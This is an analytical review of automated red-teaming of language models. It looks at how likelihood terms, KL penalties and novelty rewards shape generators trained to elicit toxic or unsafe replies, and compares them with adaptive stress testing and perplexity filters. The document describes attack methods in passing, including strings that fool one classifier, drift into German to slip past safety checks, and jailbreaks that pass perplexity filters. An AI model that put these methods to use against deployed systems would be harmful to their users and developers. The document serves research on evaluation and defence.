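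Finally, the formula describes a generator at the optimum, where it cannot collapse because every input that the reference model might produce keeps some probability. Training often falls short of this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, training will drift towards a few successful outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Importance weights can't help after a collapse, because they can only reweight inputs that the generator writes.

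### The KL penalty in 2022

Most of the experiments below, which date from 2022 to 2026, used small or long-outdated models, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. Comparisons between versions of the same search are more useful.

Perez and colleagues tested three strengths of KL penalty on their question generator, the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The target was a chatbot made by prompting the same model. Their training loss weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement-learning term by 1 − α. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question's wording overlaps with the others, so a higher score means more repetition.

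| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Generator fine-tuned on failing questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People paid to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

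Weakening the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate, but the generator then mostly asked about being invisible. The formula for π\* suggests why such a small change had such a large effect. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. At the optimum, a question with an r of 0.99 would become about 1,000 times more probable with α at 0.4 and about 46,000 times more probable with α at 0.3. Training would not have followed the formula exactly, but the formula gets the direction of the effect right.

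The effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference model. Perez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a generator they had fine-tuned on questions that drew offensive replies, and they used that same generator as the reference. The penalty therefore kept the generator close to those questions rather than to ordinary conversation.

They also produced a similar tilt without reinforcement learning. Their few-shot method sampled five questions from the untuned generator's output, with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), and put them in the generator's prompt as examples. The examples therefore roughly followed the formula for π\* with β at 0.1, but the new questions did not necessarily follow it. The method doubled the success rate to 7.7% and barely reduced variety.

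With a smaller generator, they lowered the 0.1 setting in stages. Between settings of 1 and 0.001, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, and the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 7% to 36%, while Self-BLEU hardly changed. The questions remained well formed and varied, so neither a fluency score nor a diversity score would have detected the considerable change in their content.

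Perez and colleagues compared these questions with 2,598 conversation openers from people whose job was to provoke a chatbot, not with users' questions. They cautioned that a failure on only a few generated questions might be more frequent in deployment, and advised testers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones.

### A realism loss in 2024

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) used a weighted sum. Its basic method has no separate generator. It starts with a prompt of six positions, each holding a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The target, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA, replies to this blend of tokens, and a classifier scores the safety of the reply. The method then works backwards through both models to calculate how to change each probability to make the reply less safe. At the end, it keeps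 the most probable token in each position.

The realism loss penalizes tokens to which a pretrained language model gives low probability. Its formula has no entropy term, so it is a weighted sum rather than a full KL penalty, although Wichers and colleagues describe it as a penalty on divergence.

They ran each version 200 times and measured the share of prompts that were unique and drew a reply labeled unsafe by a larger classifier, which the search had not used. The realism loss raised this share from 33% to 86%. It also made the prompts more varied, lowering Self-BLEU from 0.24 to 0.08 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

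Adding the realism loss, a likelihood term, raised the method's success rate, though a constraint would normally be expected to lower it. Wichers and colleagues credit the greater variety, and their results suggest another reason too. Without the loss, the method succeeded 71% of the time according to the classifier it was optimising against but only 33% according to the independent one. With the loss, the figures were 94% and 86%. Apparently, the search without the loss had found strings that fooled one particular classifier, and the loss steered it away from them.

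Part of the improvement came from removing German tokens from the vocabulary, which Wichers and colleagues did for the realism-loss results but not for the plain method. The searches tended to drift into German, where the safety classifier was probably weaker. On a measure that scores only the reply, the realism loss reached 62% without German tokens. With them, it reached 44% and the plain method reached 12%, so the fairer comparison still shows a large gain.

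Wichers and colleagues wanted realistic prompts because users are more likely to type them. Perplexity fell from about 72,000 to about 2,800, but prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot had a perplexity of about 96. Two of the authors rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.7 to 2.3. Most of the prompts still had repeated words or words run together. Their average toxicity also rose, from 0.73 to 0.89. Wichers and colleagues did not compare the prompts with users' inputs, and six-token strings of this quality seem unlikely to have done well in such a comparison.

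### Adding novelty to the KL penalty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to make prompts more varied without making them less successful. In their first task, a small GPT-2 generator added a few words to the opening of a film review, another GPT-2 model continued the text, and a classifier scored the continuation for hate speech. When they changed only β, the familiar trade-off appeared, with a stronger KL penalty producing more varied prompts but fewer toxic continuations, and no value of β did well on both.

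They then kept the KL penalty and added an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards. One rewards wording that differs from all earlier prompts, and the other rewards a different meaning, measured with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about). This increased variety on film reviews at about the same success rate, and increased both variety and success rate on two models trained to follow instructions.

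Adding an entropy bonus of strength λ replaces π_ref(x) in the optimum with π_ref(x) raised to the power β/(β + λ), which flattens the reference distribution. The novelty rewards fall whenever the generator repeats itself, so the optimal distribution changes during training and the tilt no longer has a fixed formula.

Hong and colleagues evidently did not think the KL penalty was enough to make prompts look like a user's. For the instruction tasks, they added a penalty from a public gibberish detector because they wanted the instructions to appear natural and human-like. The detector tests single sentences. They took the generator's starting text from film reviews and instruction datasets, and never compared the finished prompts with a record of actual use.

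Their best-known result is a set of 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model that a classifier rated as toxic. Several of the published examples are harmless questions about pets or family life that the model clumsily refused to answer. These inputs are plausible, but it is doubtful that the replies were toxic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, ran the same kind of search against that model with a different grader, Llama Guard, and found no successful prompts.

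Rewarding novelty can also prevent collapse in a search with no explicit likelihood term. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) rewarded a generator for eliciting toxic completions and for varying the prompts within each batch. Its prompts elicited toxic text 31% of the time. Without the variety reward, the prompts became repetitions of "would" and "you", and the rate was zero. Even the successful prompts repeated many phrases, which a likelihood term might have discouraged.

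### Comparing the forms directly

Lee and colleagues also had difficulty balancing failure against raw likelihood. They trained a generator to sample prompts in proportion to a toxicity score multiplied by the reference model's probability, each raised to an adjustable power. Three grammatical prompts had almost the same toxicity score, but their log-likelihood scores were −83, −88 and −26. The first two have 17 and 16 words and the third has 10, so length explains only part of the gap.

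One method adds a cut-off after the weighted search. It collects every first-stage prompt that passes thresholds for both toxicity and likelihood, then trains a new generator on those prompts, weighted equally. Against Google's Gemma-2b-it, the success rate rose from 12% to 85%. Because filtering and retraining happened together, the gain can't be attributed to the cut-off alone.

Kwon and colleagues isolated the effect of the likelihood term's form more cleanly. They kept the models fixed, generated 1,024 prompts with each version of the term, and counted the distinct successful attacks after grouping prompts with similar meanings. They ran this comparison with an existing training method and with a more stable one of their own.

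| Use of likelihood | Distinct attacks, existing method | Distinct attacks, new method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cut-off on total log-likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Cut-off on the least probable tokens only | 67 | 108 |

Without a likelihood term, the generator got stuck producing gibberish that received small, spurious toxicity scores. Any form of the term fixed this, but the cut-offs allowed far more variety than multiplication did.

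Multiplying the reward by the reference probability is the same operation as computing the Bayesian posterior. If the reference were the deployment distribution, this would produce failures in the proportions found in deployment, and a low count of distinct attacks would not be surprising, because common failures would keep recurring. However, the reference in such methods is usually the model the generator started from. Kwon and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on two collections of harmful requests, so its proportions reflect those collections. They did not compare the prompts from any version of their method with users' inputs.

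A likelihood cut-off can make red-team inputs less realistic. A threshold on total log-likelihood penalises long prompts and rare tokens, including proper nouns. A bank's customers, for example, often mention people, shops and towns. Averaging over only the least probable tokens removes the dependence on length, but names can still be among those tokens.

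## The view that likely failures are the ones to find

Developers can repair only some of the failures a search finds. A failure that users meet every day deserves attention before one they will almost never meet, so perhaps a search should look for probable failures from the start. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars worked this way before red-teamers did. In aviation they also had a record of what normally happens, which red-teamers usually lack.

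### The most likely path to a collision

A tester with enough freedom can make almost any vehicle crash. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, no driver could avoid it, and the designer learns very little from the collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Their search controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the moves each pilot makes. At step t it chooses a disturbance xₜ, whose probability depends on the current state sₜ. The aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run,

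p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up instead of multiplying them, so each step earns log p(xₜ | sₜ). At the end, a failure earns a fixed bonus, usually zero, and a safe ending costs the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Suppose three moves with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to a near-collision. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.2. Another near-collision needs three moves with a probability of 0.1 each and scores −6.9, so the search ranks it lower. Three ordinary moves with a probability of 0.5 each would score −2.1, but they leave 300 feet between the aircraft, and the penalty for that distance lowers the score to about −302. With penalties this large, likelihood only affects how the search ranks failures against each other.

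Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They took their probabilities from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, learned from radar data for the whole national airspace. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which the system told all three to climb at the same rate, a known problem that the developers were working on.

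The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions came from a model of encounters likely to end badly and the search then picked the moves. The most likely failure can still be very unlikely. In some of the near-collisions, a pilot first flew the opposite way to the instruction. In others, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues consider these sudden climbs and dives even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early alerts that make real pilots more careful. Even a reference model fitted to records of real flights can give the wrong frequencies when the system being tested changes how people behave.

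The probabilities used for driving had less evidence behind them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) set their pedestrian model by hand, so that on average the pedestrian holds course and sharp changes of speed or direction are improbable. In two of their three scenarios, the search returned a collision that was the pedestrian's fault, which they concede is of no use to the designer. The third exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

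Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for paths unlike the ones already found, 15 failures were still of that kind, but in four a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six one car followed another too closely. In a separate experiment, they counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules for long enough. The failures became relevant only with a reward for variety or a definition of fault, although likelihood was supposed to make them so.

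The single most likely failure may also not belong to the most common kind of failure. If one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can happen in a thousand ways, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, the second kind is ten times as common. But a search for the single most likely path returns the first. This problem is severe in language because people can word almost any request in countless ways.

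### What a repair is worth

A second argument for likely failures comes from software engineering, where people have long disagreed about whether to hunt for faults or to test with inputs drawn at random from expected use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call these debug testing and operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They compare the two by how often the program still fails after the testers have fixed everything they found.

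They group failing inputs into regions, each containing all the inputs that a single fix repairs. Let uᵢ be the chance that a user's input falls in region i, and dᵢ the chance that one test does. The region escapes T independent tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T, so the expected failure rate afterwards is

Σ uᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^T

Under operational testing, dᵢ equals uᵢ. Fixing a region lowers the failure rate by uᵢ, however easy or hard it was to find.

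In an invented example, a program has one common fault that affects one use in a thousand and a hundred rare faults that each affect one use in a million. Its failure rate is 11 in 10,000. When debug testers are good at finding the rare faults, each of their tests has a 0.5% chance of triggering any given rare fault and a 0.01% chance of triggering the common one. After 1,000 tests they have probably fixed 99 or all 100 of the rare faults, but the expected failure rate is still about 9 in 10,000. Operational testers find fewer than one fault on average in 1,000 tests, but they lower the expected rate to 4.7 in 10,000. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for a situation in which testers fix many faults but users hardly benefit.

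Debug testing does better than random sampling when its tests hit the important regions more often than users do. It is also the only practical option for very reliable software, whose failures are too rare for random sampling to find. But it doesn't guarantee that the program will improve, and it can't show how reliable the program has become.

Whether debug or operational testing is better can depend on how many tests are run. One of Frankl and colleagues' examples has one larger failure region, which debug testing finds easily, and 19 smaller ones, which it mostly misses. After 400 tests, debug testing has the lower expected failure rate, at 0.226% against 0.250%. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reached 0.07%, while debug testing has levelled off at 0.19%.

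Another of their results assumes that a tester has a fixed total chance of hitting a failure with each test and can divide it freely among the failure regions. With only one test, all of it should go to the most common failure. As the number of tests grows, the best division approaches equal shares. Neither division generally matches the proportions in deployment, but it never helps to give a rarer failure a higher chance of detection than a more common one. So testers who want to repair failures need to know roughly which ones are common, but they don't need a representative set of inputs. Testers who want to estimate the failure rate need a representative set, or the importance weights to correct a biased one.

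A likelihood term could help with repair by raising dᵢ where uᵢ is high, but only if the reference model assigns higher probabilities to inputs that are more frequent in real use. For operational testing, Frankl and colleagues set the stricter condition that the test profile be truly representative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports a gap between two public red-team benchmarks and ordinary chatbot traffic, which suggests that such benchmarks would not meet this condition.

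The analysis also assumes that every fix works completely and causes no new failures, which nobody can promise when retraining a language model. It measures a failure's importance by frequency alone, although Frankl and colleagues note that one could apply it separately to each level of severity. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) includes severity in the search itself, using a reward that depends on both how severe a failure is and how likely it is.

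### ASTPrompter

Hardy and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to language models with ASTPrompter. The final version appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They give three reasons for wanting low-perplexity attacks, but only one is about deployment, which is that these attacks are more likely to come up in harmless use. The other two are that filters have more trouble catching them and that they make better negative examples for training.

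The target is a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In the main experiment it is Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a second copy of the same model serves as the red-team generator. Given the text so far, s, the generator adds a passage, a, and the target continues with s′. The reward is

R = α U(s′) + ζ U(a, s′) + γ log p_target(a | s) / length(a)

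U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The first term scores the target's continuation. The second scores the generator's passage and the continuation together, because passages that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. This term can also rise because the generator's own passage is offensive. The last term is minus the logarithm of the passage's perplexity, multiplied by γ.

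Unlike the aviation reward, ASTPrompter's reward can rank a predictable passage with a safe reply above a strange passage with an unsafe one. The weighted score for the target's continuation is at most 1, and an average ASTPrompter passage loses about 0.92 for its perplexity when γ is 0.25, the setting used for the main results. Hardy and colleagues reply that the safety scores will dominate for highly unsafe text as long as the generator stays fluent, since fluent text doesn't have extreme perplexity.

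Hardy and colleagues started training from a collection of 3,103 samples of Reddit comments and kept only openings that Llama Guard rated more likely safe than unsafe, so that the generator would have to cause any failure. For each opening, the generator writes two passages and the target continues both. The version with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. Each version then serves as the opening for another pair, to a depth of three turns.

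The generator learns from the pairs by a method called identity preference optimisation. Let h be how much the generator has come to favour the preferred passage a⁺ over the rejected passage a⁻, compared with the model it started from:

h = log( π(a⁺) / π(a⁻) ) − log( π_ref(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁻) )

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so the preference h should grow to 1/(2β) and then stop, which limits how far the generator drifts. Hardy and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes the target 50, a very loose limit. Only the order of the two rewards matters, not the size of the difference, so γ matters only when it changes which passage wins. The team makes new pairs in every round because the generator's attacks change as it learns.

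One experiment compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of text over three turns. It counted a reply as unsafe if Llama Guard gave it a probability above 0.5 of being unsafe.

| Source of the added passages | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe target replies | Unsafe exchanges overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.667 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama fine-tuned on toxicity-eliciting prompts | 3.527 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
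| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 4.415 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 4.275 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.067 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies more than five times as often as the best alternative. The fine-tuned Llama's passages had slightly lower perplexity, although Hardy and colleagues conclude that ASTPrompter beat every baseline on likelihood as well. The abstract's statement that the inputs are 2.1 times more likely matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. That figure is a ratio of perplexities per token, not of the probabilities of whole passages.

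The table comes from a single training run. For the same pairing, Llama against Llama, the mean unsafety score of the replies is 0.425 in the table and 0.227 in the transfer experiments. Even the lower score is about twice the fine-tuned baseline's 0.113. The advantage over that baseline is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In the transfer experiments, Hardy and colleagues trained generators from four models and tried each against all four targets. The unsafety scores depended almost entirely on the generator. Replies to passages from the Mistral generator had a mean score between 0.66 and 0.76 whatever the target, while the mean for the TinyLlama generator never exceeded 0.07. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's original training lacked safety measures. The pattern also suggests that the passages work more by setting a tone that any base model will continue than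 by finding a weakness in one model. The generators usually brought up politics, sex or profanity.

### Do likely prompts succeed more often?

Hardy and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 1 and found that lower values produced more unsafe replies but also higher perplexity. They call the resulting trade-off curve an efficient frontier, though optimizing a weighted sum can miss useful compromises that lie inside it. They saw no clear connection between γ and the generators' strategies.

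They also sorted the prompts by perplexity and found that every method, including the baselines, had its highest rate of unsafe replies among its low-perplexity prompts. If predictable wording made attacks work better, a likelihood term would do little to lower their success rate and might even raise it.

But the comparison between methods doesn't fit that explanation. Untuned Llama wrote the most predictable text and drew the fewest unsafe replies. Success also rose with perplexity along the trade-off curve. Hardy and colleagues argue that likely prompts succeed more often within a given set, while training for unsafe replies alone shifts the whole set towards unlikely text. Both can be true, but then we can't infer from the first finding how making a particular prompt's wording more predictable would affect its success.

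The caption to their chart gives a different explanation: attacks succeed most at low perplexity because such prompts are more likely to be sampled. But sampling more low-perplexity prompts would increase the number of successes among them, not the success rate.

A shared cause is more plausible. Some Reddit threads may invite both stock phrases and hostile replies, and clichés about sex or politics are both predictable and likely to lead to unsafe text. ASTPrompter's training also selects for passages that score well on both measures, but that can't explain the pattern in the baselines.

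Incoherence could also explain part of it. A garbled prompt tends to get a garbled reply, which a grader will seldom call harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different attack method. When the target's reply had high perplexity, the harm score was almost always low. The prompt's perplexity predicted failed attacks less well, except above 100, and some high-perplexity prompts succeeded because the reply stayed fluent. A perplexity of 100 is a log perplexity of 4.6, which is above the average for every source in the ASTPrompter table. If the same pattern holds there, a likelihood term helps by keeping the search away from gibberish, and making an already fluent prompt more predictable adds little.

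An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by rewording the passage to be more or less predictable, without changing its meaning or the Reddit opening, and comparing the replies.

### Likely for whom?

ASTPrompter's likelihood term measures how readily Llama would write a passage after a Reddit comment. That is the right measure for one use, a base model writing a long text by itself. Each passage the model produces becomes part of its next input, so its own probabilities are the deployment distribution. For this use, the untuned row of the table is an operational test, and the rate of unsafe replies is 2.6%. ASTPrompter's 39% is the attack success rate of a search for inputs where the model might go wrong.

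Even for that use, the attacks are less ordinary than they seem. Hardy and colleagues say that their method barely changes perplexity compared with untuned text, and the gap in the table is only 0.6. But a gap of 0.6 per token makes a 20-token passage about 160,000 times less probable. The kind of failure need not be that much rarer, since many different passages could lead to it, but nobody has added up their probabilities.

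Chatbot users are a different source of text from the model, and even the human-written attacks in the table had a higher perplexity than Llama's own writing. The Reddit openings are real, but the generator wrote the passages that cause the failures, and Hardy and colleagues did not compare those passages with a record of what users send. Their claim about harmless use therefore rests on the assumption that text that is likely under the model is also likely to come from its users.

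Hardy and colleagues make a better case for using the attacks in training. They cite evidence that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity data, and infer that likely failures make the most useful negative examples. To test this, they trained GPT-2, a small older model, to prefer ordinary continuations to ASTPrompter's. The mean unsafety of its replies fell from 0.082 to 0.046 on one set of attacks and from 0.160 to 0.076 on another. The examples helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether they helped because they were likely. It compared the trained model with the original GPT-2, not with one trained on less probable attacks.

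They acknowledge that Llama Guard classifies a text without information about who is reading it or why. They also acknowledge that they chose the reward's weights to put its terms on similar scales and did not tune those weights. They distinguish likelihood from fluency. They leave models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, to future work.

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to language models that make decisions. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues test models that drive a simulated car from written descriptions of the road. Their search removes sensor readings, adds noise and rephrases the prompt until the model's decisions become inconsistent or dangerous. The reward has no likelihood term and treats the loss of any sensor as equally probable. Chakraborty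 and colleagues suggest that the reward could include a penalty for failures of sensors that rarely break. An engineer can get sensor failure rates from maintenance records rather than from a language model.

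## The view that the term rewards plausibility only

Sceptics expect a likelihood term to replace garbled test inputs with ones that a person could have written, but not to make the whole set resemble a service's traffic, because a language model's probabilities aren't counts of actual events. They argue that the reference model predicts writing by people other than the service's users, that its most probable text isn't typical even of its own output, and that scoring inputs one at a time can't correct the proportions of different kinds of input in the set.

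### Whose writing the model predicts

Most reference models were trained on web pages, books and other general text, and ASTPrompter uses its target model, Llama, as the reference. Hardy and colleagues also used Llama-3.1 8B to score prompts written by people. These prompts had a mean log perplexity of 4.275, compared with 3.067 for text generated by the same untuned model, so their perplexity was about 3.3 times as high (roughly 72 against 21). If Llama's distribution matched these writers', the two figures would be about equal.

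A search that keeps lowering perplexity will therefore eventually make text more predictable than human writing. ASTPrompter's passages, at 3.667, were already more predictable than the human prompts. They also varied less, with a highest log perplexity of 7.551, while the human prompts ranged from 0.445 to 14.201. Untuned Llama also produced passages above 14, so the narrower range probably comes from the training.

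But these people were trying to provoke a chatbot and may have used strange wording to do it. They were also not replying to the Reddit threads that Llama was continuing, and text is harder to predict without relevant text before it. The gap shows that Llama's writing differs from theirs but is weak evidence about ordinary users.

### Ordinary prompts that look improbable

Better evidence comes from perplexity filters, which use a likelihood cut-off to block improbable inputs, because some automated attacks add a string of gibberish to a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They then ran the filter on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots.

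The filter blocked an average of 6.3% of the harmless instructions across five models, or 8.9% when it checked each stretch of ten tokens separately. The rate ranged from about 2.5% to 16% depending on the model and filter version. Jain and colleagues round the average to one in ten and call that rate untenable for a real service. A red-team search with the same cut-off would exclude those harmless instructions while allowing every request in AdvBench.

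Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts from several public datasets. Prompts in correct English mostly had low perplexity, but some others had ten times the perplexity of the gibberish attacks. Single words and short phrases had the highest perplexity, especially those with misspellings, code, mathematics, odd symbols or words from other languages. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) has a similar warning about code, web addresses and mathematics.

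Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on length as well as perplexity, because gibberish attacks are long and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity are short. It caught 96% of the gibberish attacks in the test set and raised no false alarms, but it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had the perplexity of normal text.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared questions in African American English with standard American versions of the same questions. In 93% of pairs, the models were less certain, on average, about the next token in the African American version. Yang measured this uncertainty as entropy, the expected surprisal of the next token, which is related but not identical to perplexity. The gap remained when the models processed the text one character at a time, so unusual splits of words into tokens can't be the whole cause. The models also reasoned less accurately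 on the African American versions. A likelihood term could therefore steer a search away from users whom the target model serves worse. People who write in smaller languages probably face a similar penalty, because most reference models were trained on little text in those languages.

Many real inputs aren't sentences. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 queries from the logs of a working system that answers questions from documents. Of these, 21% were well-formed sentences, 40.4% strings of keywords, and 8.8% single words. In shopping queries, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) found that function words, such as "the" and "for", made up 20.8% of real traffic and 42.3% of the study's reference set. Function words are usually easy to predict, so a score averaged over tokens can reward a search for adding words that shoppers leave out.

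How much this matters depends on the form of the term. A lenient cut-off can remove most gibberish while rejecting few realistic prompts, since nearly 90% of the attacks that Alon and Kamfonas generated had a perplexity above 1,000. A weighted sum penalizes users' unusual writing more, because it also ranks ordinary prompts against one another, and every improbable token lowers a prompt's score. At ASTPrompter's likelihood weight of 0.25, doubling an input's perplexity lowers its reward by about 0.17, and a tenfold rise lowers it by about 0.58. The target's unsafe reply can add at most 1.

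### Probable text and typical text

Suppose the reference model did predict users perfectly. Searching for its most probable text would still produce something unusual, as a biased coin shows.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is about 0.13. The chance of getting between 85 and 95 heads is about 94%. A search for the most probable sequence therefore returns 100 heads, even though that result almost never happens.

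The low-probability parts of a prompt are things like a surname, a typo or an irrelevant detail about the user's day, but people's messages usually contain a few of them.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use a similar coin to explain the typical set. For sequences of length T, this is every sequence x that satisfies

| −log P(x) / T − H | < ε

where H is the entropy per symbol, or average surprise, and ε is a small margin. For this coin,

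H = −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325

which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.38. Sequences with exactly 90 heads have that perplexity. The sequence of 100 heads has a perplexity of 1.11, so it is too predictable to be typical unless the margin is very wide. As sequences get longer, the typical set's total probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes a process whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in any long enough sample. Neural language models don't strictly meet those conditions, so for text the typical set is an analogy.

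Dividing by length doesn't help with this, because it only corrects whole-text likelihood's bias towards short texts. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the most probable translation was usually an empty string. The coin sequences all have 100 flips, so dividing by 100 leaves their ranking unchanged.

Experiments on generated text fit the coin example. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 wrote stories and another model wrote news summaries, using several methods of choosing words. Five people rated each text. The log-probabilities of both the human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the level implied by the model's entropy. The worst-rated stories tended to be much more probable, and the pattern held when log-probability was divided by length. So past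 a certain point, a higher likelihood can make text less plausible. The models are old and the texts were English stories and summaries, so the turning point for chatbot prompts could differ.

This objection applies mainly to weighted sums. If the weight on likelihood is large enough, the optimum is the single most likely text, which is atypical of what the language model produces. A cut-off doesn't favour more likely inputs once they pass its threshold. Under a KL penalty with no failure reward, the best generator would sample from the language model as normal.

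Even in a weighted sum, the failure reward often favors less likely text. ASTPrompter's Llama passages were less predictable than untuned Llama's, so the likelihood term had not made them extremely bland. It may have done so in the Qwen version, whose passages had a mean log perplexity of 1.170 under Qwen itself (a perplexity of only about 3.2), but one would need the figure for untuned Qwen to know whether that is unusually low.

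A designer could keep the search from removing every surprise by rewarding closeness to the perplexity of real user messages instead of the lowest possible perplexity. However, the remaining surprises might still differ from those in real messages. For example, ninety heads followed by ten tails has exactly the typical perplexity for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but it doesn't look like a record of random flips.

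### Why single scores cannot fix a mixture

A likelihood score for one input contains no information about the other inputs in the set. If a tester adds up the scores of a thousand inputs, the highest possible total comes from a thousand copies of the highest-scoring input. A rule against duplicates would still allow a thousand versions of the same question. A fitness function can detect that a pharmacy test set has too many questions about combining medicines only if it measures the set as a whole.

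The objection that the term rewards only plausibility applies in full when likelihood is used as a tie-break, a cut-off or part of a weighted sum. It applies less to a KL penalty, which compares whole distributions and pulls the generator towards the reference model's proportions. Even then, the inputs can be unrepresentative if the reference model learned from text unlike what users write in deployment, and the failure reward still shifts the generator towards inputs that cause failures.

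In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur measured how far two collections of fluent harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from real traffic. Kaur compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using two measures of similarity. One was based on shared words, with more weight on rarer ones, and the other on sentence embeddings.

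| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. Part of that ratio is probably due to the variety of real queries, since a recipe request and a coding question also have little in common. It would therefore be useful to compare real queries with one another too. On two further measures of distance, the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from real traffic, so testing on both would still not be equivalent to testing on ordinary use.

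Neither benchmark came from a search with a likelihood term, so these figures don't measure what such a term does. But Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench prompt, so every prompt in AdvBench was more predictable than the 6% of harmless instructions that the filter blocked. AdvBench would therefore look at least as ordinary as those instructions by a likelihood score, yet its contents are very different from what most people ask.

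Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, while a deployed model also receives misuse and deliberate attacks, including attacks in code or in other languages. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

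Whatever the similarity scores, a test set that produces no failures puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate without some assumption linking the test distribution to deployment. The failures could all be on inputs that users send constantly but the tests hardly ever include.

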